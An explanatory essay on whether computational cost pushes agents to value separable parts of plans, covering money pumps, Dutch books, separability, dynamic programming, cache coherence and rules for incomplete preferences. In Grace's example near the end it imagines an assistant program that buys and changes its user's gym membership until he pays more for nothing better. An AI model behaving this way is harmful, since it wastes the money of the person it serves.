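# The computational cost of valuing whole plans instead of separable parts

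## What it means to value a whole plan, and why the number of plans matters

Expected utility theory is decision theory's standard account of how an agent should choose under uncertainty, given what it believes and wants. The agent assigns a number (a utility) to each possible outcome of a plan, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, adds up the results, and prefers the plan with the higher total. According to one well-known family of arguments for the theory, an agent whose preferences or beliefs break its rules will accept a series of trades that is sure to leave it worse off. A common reply is that the agent can consider the trades together, see the loss and decline.

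But evaluating a whole set takes computation. Thirty items can form more than a billion different sets, and the number of possible plans grows even faster. An agent that values parts one at a time and adds up the results has much less to compute. Limited computing power may therefore push agents to value parts separately, and from there towards expected utility, whatever philosophers conclude about the trades. Whether this is right depends a good deal on which of several things "valuing parts separately" means.

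### A money pump in three trades

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) opens with an example set in a dean's office in 1955. A professor holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. Contract B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the prestige outweighs a small difference in pay. But she prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more. The dean charges her $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. She wanted each trade at that price. She ends up with her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades. Philosophers call an agent in this position a money pump.

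The professor considered each trade as though it were the last, and looking ahead would have protected her. If she knows there will be three offers, she can predict that at the last one she would pay to trade B back for A. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave her with A and less money, which she likes less than C. So she takes C and stops.

A cleverer exploiter can get around this. In what Gustafsson calls the Upfront Money Pump, the first offer is to pay a small fee to keep A and receive no further offers. If she refuses, she may swap A for B. If she refuses again, she may swap A for C. Reasoning backward, she sees that she would accept C at the last offer. The middle offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and she would take B. At the first offer, she is then choosing between B and A minus the fee, so she pays the fee to keep a contract she could have kept for free by refusing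 every offer.

Now compare the plans whole. Refusing all three offers ends in A, and accepting the first ends in A minus the fee. Nobody who likes money ranks the second above the first, so an agent that ranks complete plans and sticks to the one it picks never pays. (Sticking to a plan even where a later choice, viewed alone, would favour something else goes by the name of resolute choice.)

When the professor's preferences form a cycle, no plan is best, because for each of the four possible endings there is another that the professor likes better. Gustafsson considers a weaker rule, which excludes an option only if some rival beats both it and everything it beats. That rule excludes A-minus-the-fee but not A, B or C. Valuing whole plans is enough to reject the losing plan here, but it doesn't settle which of the others to follow.

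### The package principle

A parallel literature deals with beliefs. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money however the world turns out, and Hájek's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows how to construct one. Suppose an agent has a credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) of 0.3 that one horse will win a race and 0.3 that another will, but a credence of 0.7 that one or the other will. The laws of probability require 0.6. If the agent uses its credences as prices for bets that pay $1, it will sell a bet on each horse for 30 cents and buy a bet on "one or the other" for 70 cents. The payouts cancel whatever the result, so the agent loses 10 cents.

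The agent judged each of these three transactions to be fair, meaning worth exactly zero, so it valued all three together at zero and had no objection to them. Adding the values this way assumes the package principle, which *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) states as follows: an agent that ought to pay X for one bet and Y for another ought to pay X + Y for both. Frederic Schick attacked this principle in "Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps" (1986), arguing that three bets together need not be worth the sum of what they are worth separately. An agent that values the three bets as a set sees that they lose 10 cents in total and rejects them, even with the same odd credences.

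Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, shows exactly which step the objection denies. For two propositions p and q that cannot both be true, the Dutch book needs two equalities:

value of the bet on p + value of the bet on q = value of the two bets held together = value of one bet on "p or q"

The right-hand equality is hard to reject, because the pair of bets pays out exactly when the single bet does, and pricing them differently would be inconsistent. The left-hand equality is the package principle, which does not follow from consistency alone. If the bets come one after another, an agent that already holds the first can price the second by how much it adds to the value of the pair, which may differ from what the agent would pay for the second bet on its own.

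A package of bets can be worth less than the sum of its parts. Armendt imagines a traveller with $2 who needs $1 for the bus but would rather take a $6 cab. Risking $1 to win $6 if a die shows a six looks good to him, and so does the same bet on a five. He won't take both, because losing both means walking home. A package can also be worth more than the sum of its parts, as when two prizes are each too small to buy a bus ticket but together buy one. Hájek adds a case in which making one bet changes the odds on another. A man is confident that his wife is in a good mood until he bets on an election, because she hates such bets. Hájek also borrows an example from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, in which Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many slices and Eve may stay in the Garden so long as she eats only finitely many. Each slice is worth taking, but taking all of them would be a disaster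 because she would have to leave.

Defenders of Dutch book arguments usually answer that the payoffs should be in utility, not dollars, so that the walk home counts as part of the bet. Armendt adds that the natural reason for valuing a pair of bets at less than their sum, that losses compound, applies equally to a single bet at double the stake. In his view, anyone who represents a belief by one betting rate has already set such effects aside. He concedes that this reply covers only packages worth less than the sum of their parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* is more critical of the move to utilities, because it assumes, directly or indirectly, that utilities add. Defenders can't avoid the problem by using only bets that don't interfere with one another, because, as Hájek points out, an agent might break the laws of probability only over propositions where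 interference occurs.

Schwarz, in *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument*, sees no clear reason why an agent that cares about the net result of all its transactions should make all three transactions. To repair the argument, he imagines a second agent with the same credences that cares only about the transaction in front of it, a desire he admits is weird. The package principle seems to require roughly this kind of desire. The principle describes some agents well enough, but it is a poor premise for showing that every agent's values must be additive.

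### Separability across items, times and chance events

Preferences are separable when the ranking of options for one part does not depend on what happens in the other parts. Whether preferences are separable can depend on how the plan is divided into parts.

The parts may be items in a bundle. Fishburn and Wakker, in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (1995), call this kind of separability conjoint independence, which means that when two bundles share some items, those items don't affect which bundle ranks higher. Shoes violate this condition because extra left shoes are worth more to someone who has matching right shoes. Apples and pears can violate it for the opposite reason, if having plenty of one makes the other worth less.

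The parts may also be stretches of time. Someone who wants fish for dinner because lunch was beef has preferences that do not separate across the day. Gustafsson relies on a related principle, Decision-Tree Separability, under which the rational status of an option depends only on what the agent can still reach. The agent can still care about what lunch was, because Gustafsson's final outcomes describe everything the agent cares about, which can include lunch. But the principle rules out caring about a branch of the tree merely because it was once open.

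Finally, the parts may be chance events. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) gives the example of a commuter choosing between the train and a bicycle on a day when it may rain. If her preferences are separable across chance events, how she ranks the train and the bicycle in the rain does not depend on what either would be like in dry weather. And if she prefers the bicycle both in the rain and in dry weather, she prefers it before she knows the weather. Decision theorists call this last rule the sure-thing principle.

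Expected utility requires only separability across chance events. Its formula sums over the ways the world might turn out, and the utility for each is that of the *complete* outcome. An agent can give a left shoe alone utility 0, a right shoe alone 0, and the pair 10, so that a coin flip for the pair is worth 5. It can therefore reject the package principle for goods and still maximise expected utility. Expected utility doesn't require separability across time either, since an outcome can be a whole life with its events in a certain order.

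John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the modern theory in 1944, observed that the possible results of a lottery are mutually exclusive, so they cannot complement one another as a left shoe and a right shoe do. The economist Paul Samuelson at first hesitated to accept the full condition, but changed his mind in 1950 after "much brooding over the magic words," as quoted by Fishburn and Wakker. Fishburn and Wakker also show that the sure-thing principle and conjoint independence are mathematically the same condition, so anything special about chance events must come from what the parts represent.

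Many people's choices break this condition. The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known case in 1953. There are a hundred tickets, and the first offer is between $1 million for certain and a lottery in which 89 tickets pay $1 million, ten pay $5 million and one pays nothing. Many people take the certain million. The second offer is between a lottery in which eleven tickets pay $1 million and one in which ten pay $5 million, with the rest paying nothing. Here most people choose the chance of $5 million. The two offers differ only in what 89 of the tickets pay, which is $1 million in the first offer and nothing in the second, whichever option a person takes. Someone who chooses the safe option first and the risky one second is therefore ranking the results on the other eleven tickets differently depending on what those 89 pay. No assignment of utilities to the sums of money reproduces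 that pattern. Whether the pattern is irrational remains in dispute, and *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* argues that the usual case against it fails.

### Stored values and hard problems

Separable preferences are different from decomposed computation, which means working out the value of a whole from stored values of its parts. Suppose a pile of shoes is worth $10 for every complete pair. The value of another left shoe depends on how many right shoes there are, so these preferences are not separable. But an agent can still work out the value of any pile by storing the counts of left and right shoes and comparing them. Observing that an agent computes by parts therefore does not establish that its preferences are separable. Conversely, an agent whose values add perfectly could use the most wasteful method, a table with an entry for every possible bundle.

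For choices spread over time, the main method of decomposed computation is dynamic programming. It starts at the last choices the agent could face, finds the better act at each, and stores its value. It then works back one stage at a time to the first choice. At each stage, it values each act by averaging the stored values of the points the act might lead to, weighted by their probabilities, and keeps the better act and its value. The professor facing the Upfront Money Pump reasoned backward in this way, on a very small scale.

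The method finds the best plan only if the best thing to do from each point onwards is part of the best plan overall. This holds for an expected-utility maximiser that revises its probabilities in the standard way and whose outcomes record everything it cares about, but not for Allais's choosers. If chance first settles whether the winning ticket is among the 89, and the agent chooses only if it is not, then under both offers the agent chooses between $1 million for certain and ten chances in eleven of $5 million. A single stored answer cannot be right for both offers, because the agent's ranking of complete plans favours the certain million under one and the gamble under the other. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* describes a chooser called Frieda who takes the certain million each time she reaches this point. Under the second offer, she therefore follows a plan she would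 have rejected at the outset.

When dynamic programming fails, the usual evidence that no other shortcut works is a proof that the problem is NP-hard. Computer scientists count a method as fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square. The square of 30 is 900, whereas 1 doubled thirty times is over a billion. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check, even if finding one may be slow. An example is whether some of the numbers on a list add up to exactly a given total. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most specialists doubt that one exists.

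NP-hardness describes a problem's worst cases, so an NP-hard problem can still have many easy instances. A huge number of candidates doesn't by itself make a problem hard, either. A road map may contain astronomically many routes between two towns, but dynamic programming finds the shortest without listing them all. Anyone stating a hardness theorem for planning therefore has to specify which preferences and which kinds of problem it covers.

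### Counting plans and bundles

On Gustafsson's definition, a plan specifies what to choose at every point the agent can reach while following it. It needs no instructions for points that its earlier choices rule out.

Suppose a problem has *n* stages, with two acts available at each and two possible observations after each act. A decision point is a history of acts and observations so far. There is one at the first stage, four at the second and sixteen at the third, for a total of (4^n − 1)/3 over all *n* stages. A plan needs to cover fewer points because it fixes the agent's acts, so only the observations vary. It covers one point at the first stage, two at the second and four at the third, for a total of 2^n − 1. Each of these points has two possible acts, so there are 2^(2^n − 1) different plans.

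| Stages | Decision points | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 21 | 128 |
| 4 | 85 | 32,768 |
| 5 | 341 | 2,147,483,648 |
| 6 | 1,365 | about 9.2 × 10^18 |

At five stages, dynamic programming makes 341 comparisons between two acts. An agent with no shortcut has to value more than two billion plans, each with 32 possible endings. The number of comparisons also grows exponentially, roughly quadrupling with each extra stage, but each extra stage squares the number of plans and then doubles it. A computer that values a million plans a second would need about 36 minutes for five stages and about 290,000 years for six.

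The number of bundles grows more slowly, but still exponentially, doubling with each added item. Thirty items have only 30 individual values but form 2^30, or 1,073,741,824, bundles, counting the empty one. An expected-utility maximiser may value these bundles in any way it likes, and if the values follow no pattern, it has to store more than a billion of them. The shoe owner's preferences are not separable, yet he needs only two counts. The next question is which agents can avoid comparing every bundle.

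## The case that cost forces agents to value parts separately

One answer is that an agent can avoid comparing every plan or bundle only by valuing parts separately, and that this habit leads on to expected utility. Different authors supply different pieces of the argument. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. The number of possible plans grows much faster than any agent's computing power.
2. If preferences are not separable, the best choice in one part of a plan can depend on the rest of the plan. The agent then cannot work out the value of each part once, store it and reuse it.
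3. An agent with limited computing power has to reuse stored values in order to plan at all, so it comes to value parts separately.
4. An agent that values parts separately while its preferences break expected utility theory will, in some situations, pay for nothing or follow a plan it likes less than another it could have followed.
5. Such losses push the agent, or whoever builds or selects it, towards expected utility.

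Step 1 is arithmetic, and no computer improves at anything like the rate at which extra stages multiply plans.

Step 2 is also mathematical, and *Implementing resolute choice under uncertainty* explains why. Dynamic programming relies on Bellman's principle, which no longer holds once the choice in one branch of a decision tree may depend on what lies outside that branch. But this rules out only one way to save computation. The shoe owner's preferences aren't separable either, and he needs only two counts.

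Step 4 is partly mathematical, since a theorist can construct a situation in which a given agent loses, but whether the agent ever meets that situation is a question of fact. Steps 3 and 5 are predictions about agents, and step 3 looks weaker. An agent that can't find its best plan might come to value things differently, but it might also keep its preferences and settle for a plan that is good enough.

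### Savage's small worlds

The classic source for step 1 is *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, first published in 1954), which extended expected utility to agents who have only subjective probabilities. Savage treats a chain of decisions as one decision. In his example, a man is about to break a sixth egg, possibly rotten, into a bowl that holds five good ones. If the egg is rotten, he will have to find something else for breakfast. Savage splits the act "break into bowl" into several acts, such as "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast". The man picks one of these complete plans at the start and has nothing left to decide.

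Savage sums up this approach with the proverb "Look before you leap". Carried to its limit, it would require a person to choose a detailed policy for the rest of his life, taking into account every way the world might be. Savage calls this "utterly ridiculous" because it is so far beyond human ability. Even planning a picnic or playing a game of chess this way is too much. So he recommends applying the principle only within "small worlds", problems that a person has artificially cut down until it can be applied. He admits that he has no rule for choosing small worlds and suspects that it takes judgement and experience.

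This supports step 1 well, but it fits poorly with the rest of the argument. Savage describes his own expected-utility maximiser as overwhelmed, so the size of the task burdens agents that follow the theory as well as those that break it. And his agent still compares complete plans inside a small world.

Small worlds do implicitly introduce some separability. Someone who plans a picnic without thinking about the rest of the month will plan it well only if his ranking of picnics doesn't depend on the rest of the month. If it does, say because money is short, he is acting as though his preferences were separable when they are not. This is weaker than step 3, because he is making an approximation for lack of time rather than coming to value picnics separately, and he might well drop it if someone reminded him that he was short of money.

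Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, thinks that in a world small enough for an agent to examine every contingency beforehand, it would be irrational to change one's mind when one of them occurs. But in a large world, the agent will have given little thought to contingencies that seemed unlikely, and it would be foolish not to reconsider when one of them occurs. Computational cost is therefore a reason to distrust resolute choice, since the agent's plan may rest on very little thought. This doesn't support step 5, though. Binmore also rejects the claim that Savage's theory is the only rational way to decide in all situations.

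### A cache for a number game

Savage explains why an agent can't compare everything. John Wentworth's *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (2024) shows what the agent can do instead and how much computation this saves. A cache stores results a program has already computed so that the program can reuse them.

Wentworth's example is a game played with whole numbers from 0 to 99. The player starts with one of them and has ten turns. On each turn he makes one of four moves:

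- double the number if it is divisible by 5, and otherwise leave it alone;
- add 2;
- subtract 1;
- halve the number if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add 1.

A move that would take the number outside the range does nothing. Utility depends only on the final number.

Four moves on each of ten turns make 4^10 = 1,048,576 sequences from a single starting number. But many of those sequences pass through the same numbers, and whenever the player holds 23 with five turns left, the best way to continue is the same however he got there. So he can make a table. Let V(n, t) be the best final utility he can reach if he holds the number n after t turns. The last column is just the utility of each final number. He fills in the earlier columns backwards, and from 23 the four moves lead to 23, 25, 22 and 70, so the table has to satisfy

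V(23, 5) = max{ V(23, 6), V(25, 6), V(22, 6), V(70, 6) }

The table has 1,000 entries, one for each of the 100 numbers at each of the ten turns, and each entry takes four look-ups. About 4,000 look-ups therefore give the best play from every starting number. With twenty turns, the table needs about 8,000 look-ups, while there are more than a trillion possible sequences from a single starting number.

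Wentworth calls a cache coherent when all of these local equations hold. If they hold and the last column matches the utilities, every entry is correct, and a player who always moves to the highest entry gets the best result available. An observer can detect a tampered entry by checking it against only a few neighbouring entries. The equations for the earlier turns don't depend on what the final numbers are worth, so an observer can test an agent's stored values without knowing its goal. If the equations fail, the agent isn't maximising any utility function over final numbers.

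A similar test works on behaviour. Suppose an agent always moves from a cookie to a carrot, from a carrot to a pizza, and from a pizza back to a cookie. If it is following stored values and there are no ties, each item must have a higher value than the one before it, which is impossible in a loop. Wentworth and David Lorell prove a general version in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024). Some patterns of behaviour are optimal only if every final state is equally good, and these are exactly the patterns whose inconsistencies link all the final states together. For example, suppose an agent can reach any state from any other but always stays where it is. This is optimal only if every state it might start in is one of the best, so all the states must be equally good.

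Neither result depends on a dean who collects fees, which seems to be their main advance over money-pump arguments. An agent with a corrupted cache fails to reach its goal even if nobody tries to exploit it.

However, the number game contains no chance, so it can't show that an agent should weigh outcomes by their probabilities. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this. They think random transitions are easy to add, but that uncertainty about the current state "completely destroys the proof". Even adding random transitions requires a new assumption. If a move can lead to several numbers, the player needs a rule for combining their cache entries into one. Averaging the entries by probability gives expected utility, but using a cache doesn't require that rule.

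### Caring about how one gets there

The equation for 23 also assumes that the player cares only about the final number. One commenter on *Coherence of Caches and Agents* objects that most people are not like that. His example is Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually but also to act with honour all the way. Bob acts purposefully without maximising a utility function over final states. The commenter cites his own post, *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, which makes a similar point about wanting to be able to switch an AI off, which he doesn't see as a preference about future states.

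Wentworth had already mentioned utility over whole trajectories (complete histories of what the agent does and what happens) and set it aside as not very interesting. His reason is that any system at all maximises *some* utility function of that kind, namely one that gives a high score to whatever the system does and a low score to everything else. Rewards along the way raise the same difficulty. A reply in the comments shows how to take any table of values, however corrupt, and invent rewards that make it correct:

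reward for moving from x to x′ at turn t = V(x, t) − V(x′, t + 1)

If the table gives 23 a value of 10 and 25 a value of 7 one turn later, the move from 23 to 25 earns a reward of 3, and the books balance. (The comment prints the difference the other way round, apparently by a slip.)

How much does Bob's case damage the argument from cost? Suppose the player of the number game finds some moves dishonourable and subtracts a few points each time he makes one. The equation becomes

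V(n, t) = max over moves m of [ r(n, m) + V(m(n), t + 1) ]

where m(n) is the number that move m leads to and r(n, m) is zero or a penalty. The table is the same size and still takes about 4,000 look-ups of stored values. If a single dishonourable move would spoil everything, the player can add a yes-or-no mark to each entry to record whether he has made one, which doubles the work. So Bob can afford to be Bob. Cheap planning doesn't require an agent to care only about final states, and anyone who argues from caches to single-minded pursuit of distant goals needs a further reason. The claim that cost favours separable preferences survives, because in the version with penalties Bob's values still add up turn by turn.

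Wentworth ignores trajectories because a theory that allows every possible utility function over histories excludes no behaviour, not even a rock's. This is correct, but it concerns what an observer can rule out and has little bearing on what an agent can compute. A utility function rigged to fit a rock's behaviour takes no computation to maximise. A player who wants never to hold the same number twice has a preference that nobody rigged to fit his behaviour, but the simple table no longer works for him, because the best continuation from 23 now depends on which numbers he has already used. If he makes a separate entry for every history, he needs 1,398,101 entries from a single start, which is more than the number of complete sequences. Preferences over trajectories can require trivial or prohibitive amounts of computation, and calling them all uninteresting hides that difference.

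A comment under *Consequentialism and corrigibility* suggests a middle ground, in which an outcome may depend on some information about the trajectory but not all of it. Another, under *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, shows that whether an agent counts as coherent depends heavily on what counts as a state. A language model writes by adding text piece by piece, so if each state is the whole text so far, no two routes lead to the same state. The local equations then constrain nothing, and every language model counts as coherent, which the commenter finds unsatisfying.

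Wentworth and Lorell reply that coherence has always concerned utility over some specific thing far from the decision, such as the state of the world much later, rather than utility over anything at all. This makes the theorem meaningful again, but only for agents with that kind of utility function. A critic commenting on *A simple toy coherence theorem* asks why we should expect a superintelligence to have one. The theorem gives no reason to expect this, and neither does computational cost, as Bob shows.

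### The case against resolute choice

Unlike the number game, the decision trees in Dubois, Fargier and colleagues (2015), in *Deciding under ignorance*, do contain uncertainty, of an extreme kind. The agent knows what might happen but has no probabilities. It uses a rule that the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed, which scores an option by its worst and best possible results:

score = α × worst + (1 − α) × best

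The number α, between 0 and 1, measures pessimism. This rule violates expected utility theory because it ignores everything between the two extremes.

In their main example, the agent can take a payoff of 0 or carry on. If it carries on, events beyond its control determine which of two choices it faces. One is between W, which pays 10 or 20, and X, which pays 2 or 25. The other is between Y, which pays 1 or 19, and Z, which pays 0 or 24. There are therefore four plans for carrying on, and the last column gives their scores for an agent with α = 6/13.

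| Plan | Possible payoffs | Score at the outset | With α = 6/13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W and Y | 10, 20, 1, 19 | α + 20(1 − α) | 11.23 |
| W and Z | 10, 20, 0, 24 | 24(1 − α) | 12.92 |
| X and Y | 2, 25, 1, 19 | α + 25(1 − α) | 13.92 |
| X and Z | 2, 25, 0, 24 | 25(1 − α) | 13.46 |

No plan beats X and Y at any level of pessimism. But if α is above 5/13, an agent that reaches the first choice prefers W, and if α is below 5/6, an agent that reaches the second prefers Z. So if α is between 5/13 and 5/6, the agent will want to abandon the plan whichever choice it reaches.

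This is because the worst result of the whole plan always comes from the second choice, where the agent may end up with 1 or 0. The difference between 10 and 2 at the first choice doesn't affect that worst result, so the agent prefers X because 25 is more than 20. When the agent reaches the first choice, it can no longer end up with 1 or 0. The worst it can do is now 10 with W or 2 with X, and a fairly cautious agent takes W. A resolute agent would still choose X, even though it no longer has its original reason to overlook the 2.

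Dubois and colleagues conclude that resolute choice is not always psychologically acceptable. They identify three principles that expected utility satisfies but Hurwicz's rule can't satisfy all at once. Dynamic consistency requires the agent to keep endorsing its plan as it carries it out. Consequentialism requires each choice to depend only on what can still happen. Tree reduction requires the agent to score a plan only by its possible final results, regardless of the order in which it learns things. Theorists usually give up consequentialism and look for the best plan by more complicated methods. Dubois and colleagues would rather give up tree reduction, because in their view the shape of the tree carries information that the agent ought to use.

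Their alternative, which builds on work by Jean-Yves Jaffray, is dynamic programming with Hurwicz's rule instead of averaging. The agent treats the best score at each later choice as a sure payment when it applies the rule one step earlier. With α = 6/13, it stores 15.38 for W and 12.92 for Z, then combines them into a value of about 14.25 for carrying on. *Deciding under Ignorance*, the published chapter, lists computational efficiency among the attractions of expected utility and suggests that dynamic programming may give more intuitive answers here than scoring whole plans.

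This is probably the best support for step 3, because it gives an agent a reason to choose part by part even when it could evaluate whole plans. But it depends on sharing the intuition about W. Someone who thinks an agent should judge a plan by what it might lead to will reply that, for every α between 5/13 and 5/6, the plan W and Z scores exactly 1 less at the outset than the plan X and Y, and that the agent has needlessly lost that point. It's hard to see how either side could prove its case from the tree alone.

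The lost point doesn't amount to exploitation, because the agent has not locked in a loss. W and Z can yield 24 where X and Y would have yielded 19. Dubois and colleagues also do not go on to step 5. Their agent values parts separately, plans with little computation and still follows Hurwicz's rule.

### From stored values to expected utility

Other agents of this kind do lose outright. In an example from Gilbert and Spanjaard (2017), an agent whose preferences run in a circle correctly predicts its own later choices and still, like the professor who didn't look ahead, pays for a series of exchanges that brings it back to where it started. They add that even without circular preferences, an agent whose preferences are not separable across chance events can get into trouble. Looking ahead may lead it to choose one plan when another gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of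 payoff and a better chance of reaching some. A resolute agent avoids both kinds of loss. Step 4 therefore applies only to agents that have already taken step 3, and an agent can escape the rest of the argument if valuing whole plans turns out to be computationally feasible.

Examples like these also don't establish a general rule. *There are no coherence theorems* argues that none of the commonly cited theorems states that agents that can't be represented as maximising expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies (ones that are worse than an available alternative). The general claim requires further premises about the agent and the choices it will face.

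Grace (2021) gives the most careful defence of step 5, in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Grace treats coherence as an incentive that can act in three ways. Agents may reform their own preferences, designers or selection processes may favour coherent agents, and coherent agents may outcompete others. She imagines an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 to add morning classes, and then saves $1 by limiting the user to evenings. The user now pays $6 for something no better than the $5 membership. An observer could invent a utility function that fits exactly this sequence. But if the program wants its user to have a good membership and to keep his money, it has a reason to change, and so does whoever built it. This also answers part of the worry about trajectories, because an agent's actual values may conflict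 even when its behaviour fits some invented goal.

Savage seems to have felt this kind of pressure. Binmore recounts that when Savage met Allais in Paris and learned that his answers to Allais's problem were inconsistent, he revised them until they were consistent. He did this without anyone having taken money from him. Most people don't follow his example. Grace says that nobody knows how strong the pressure is, and points out that humans still choose inconsistently in Allais's problem after hundreds of thousands of years. She is wary of reading too much into that, since well-designed computers have quickly done things that took humans far longer.

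## The case that whole plans can be valued at an affordable cost

Defenders of whole-plan valuation accept that an agent can't examine every plan, but deny that it must therefore value parts separately. Avoiding a sure loss takes much less work than finding the best plan. For example, an agent facing thirty bets can avoid a sure loss by valuing the set it is about to hold, without valuing the other billion sets it might have held.

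Take the bettor with credences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.7. It has already sold a bet on the first horse for 30 cents, and someone now offers 30 cents for a bet on the second. Taken alone, this sale looks fair. But the two sales together bring in 60 cents and cost $1 if either horse wins, which the agent thinks 70% likely, so it values the pair at 60 − 70 = −10 cents and declines. That took one valuation, and each further offer would take one more. (It does assume that the agent remembers to consult its opinion about "one or the other".)

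An agent that declines bad packages may still fail to find good ones. To do better, it can commit itself to a plan, add a check that takes little computation to each choice, or limit the number of plans it considers. It can also use search methods such as branch and bound, which discards a whole group of plans once it establishes that none of them can beat the best plan found so far.

### Keeping to a plan

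Edward McClennen gave the best-known defence of resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He argued on pragmatic grounds that an agent that can carry out its plans does better by its own standards than one that has to plan around its future failure to follow them. In the Upfront Money Pump, for example, a resolute professor refuses all three offers and keeps A for free.

When she reaches the last offer, however, she still prefers C to A, and it isn't obvious why an old plan should override that preference. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, offers a way to avoid this conflict when it comes from chance events. As *Nash Equilibrium with Non-Expected Utility* summarises his view, an agent derives its later preferences from its earlier ones by taking into account the risks it has already borne, so its later choices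 always match its plan.

Machina's own example is a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather flip a coin than simply hand it to either. The coin favours Abigail. Benjamin then points out that his mother prefers flipping a coin to giving Abigail the treat, and demands another flip. She tells him that he has had his chance. Her preference for a fair flip hasn't changed, but a fair flip has now taken place. (Someone could write the flip into the outcome, as "Abigail gets the treat after a fair flip", and then the mother may be maximising expected utility after all.)

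The same reasoning lets Allais's choosers stick to their plan under each offer, even after they learn that the winning ticket is not among the 89. Machina's account doesn't help the professor, though. The dean's offers involve no chance, so she has borne no risks that could change her mind about C.

Machina's comparison of risk with consumption, which he uses to defend his view, suggests that an agent can take past risks into account without remembering every risk it has ever faced. Someone whose taste in dinner depends on lunch doesn't have to recall every meal since childhood before she can order. How far back she has to remember depends on her preferences. Similarly, the mother only needs to remember whether she has flipped the coin, and Allais's choosers only need to remember what the 89 tickets would have paid.

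Even an agent that cares about its whole range of possible results can often keep a short record of past risks. If there are ten possible prizes, it can store ten numbers, each the total chance it once had of winning that prize in ways that are no longer possible. Some of those ways involved further choices, so the numbers depend on what the agent would have chosen, and it can fill them in only after it has settled on a plan. Remembering past risks may therefore take little memory even when choosing the plan took a lot of computation.

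Carrying out the plan may also take little computation, since the agent only has to look up one instruction at each stage. But storing the plan can take a lot of memory. In the problem with two acts and two observations at each stage, a complete plan for five stages contains 31 instructions, and one for thirty stages contains more than a billion. Resolute choice is practical over long periods only if the agent can state its plan briefly, as the professor can with "refuse every offer".

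### Remembering what one has refused

Another proposal concerns agents with incomplete preferences. An agent's preferences are incomplete if, for some pair of options, it neither prefers one to the other nor regards them as equally good. Elliott Thornley's example in *There are no coherence theorems* is a choice between a Fabergé egg (A) and a long-lost wedding album (B). The agent has no preference between them, and still has none when a dollar is added to the egg. If it regarded the egg and the album as equally good, it would prefer the egg with the dollar. Expected utility theory rules out incomplete preferences because it gives every option a number, and any two numbers can be compared.

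Let A− be the egg minus a dollar. The agent prefers A to A−, but it has no preference between B and either of them. It can keep A or move on to a second choice, between A− and B. Since it doesn't prefer A to B, it may move on. Since it doesn't prefer B to A−, it may then take A−, which leaves it a dollar worse off than if it had kept A.

Thornley's rule is that the agent never chooses an option it likes less than one it turned down earlier. At the second choice, it compares A− with A and B with A. A− fails and B passes, so it takes B. This takes two comparisons, while listing the three plans and comparing every pair takes three. The difference is tiny here but grows with the number of offers. Suppose the agent gets *n* offers, each a choice between two definite items. If it compares the two items with each other and with everything it has already refused, it makes *n*² comparisons in all.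 Thirty offers take 900 comparisons, although there are more than a billion ways to answer them. If every item is an egg or an album with some money added or removed, the agent needs to remember only the best egg and the best album it has refused. It then makes at most five comparisons per offer, or 150 for thirty offers.

Thornley also argues that the rule never makes the agent act against its preferences. Suppose the agent has refused A and must now choose between D and E. The rule would make it act against its preferences if it forbade D because the agent likes D less than A, leaving only E, which the agent likes even less. But an agent that foresaw this would not have refused A, because it prefers A to both.

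This proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive (if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z), that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices. The total computation therefore includes looking ahead as well as the 900 comparisons. The count also assumes that the agent refuses definite items. If it refuses a branch containing many further choices, it may have to remember everything it could have obtained there.

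A policy that needs no foresight takes less computation, but it can miss gains available to an agent that plans ahead. In a comment under *Why Not Subagents*, Thornley discusses John Wentworth's earlier suggestion that an agent like the one in the example above should trade only for something it strictly prefers to what it has. This takes one comparison per offer and no memory, and it protects that agent, which keeps A. But suppose the agent could swap A for B and then B for A+, the egg plus a dollar. It would refuse B and never get the extra dollar.

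Thornley's rule, read literally, may not prevent this either, because an agent that keeps A at the first offer hasn't previously turned anything down.

### Petersen's rule for whole plans

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* closes this gap by applying its rule to plans. The rule is based on Strong Maximality, from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Under Strong Maximality, an agent eliminates every option it likes less than some other option, then any remaining option it regards as exactly as good as an eliminated one. Under Petersen's version, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent does this with its available plans and breaks ties against plans that an alternative beat at an earlier point.

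In the egg example, the agent can plan to keep A, to move on and take A−, or to move on and take B. It rejects the plan that ends in A− because keeping A is better. If it moves on, A− and B look equally acceptable, but it has already rejected the plan for A−, so it takes B. If it can instead swap A for B and then B for A+, it sees from the start that making both trades is better than keeping A.

Petersen proves that, when there is no uncertainty, this agent never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain, even if it reconsiders its plan at every step. The result also holds under uncertainty, as long as no event's probability depends on what the agent plans to do after that event. For an agent that reasons backward, the result holds without this condition.

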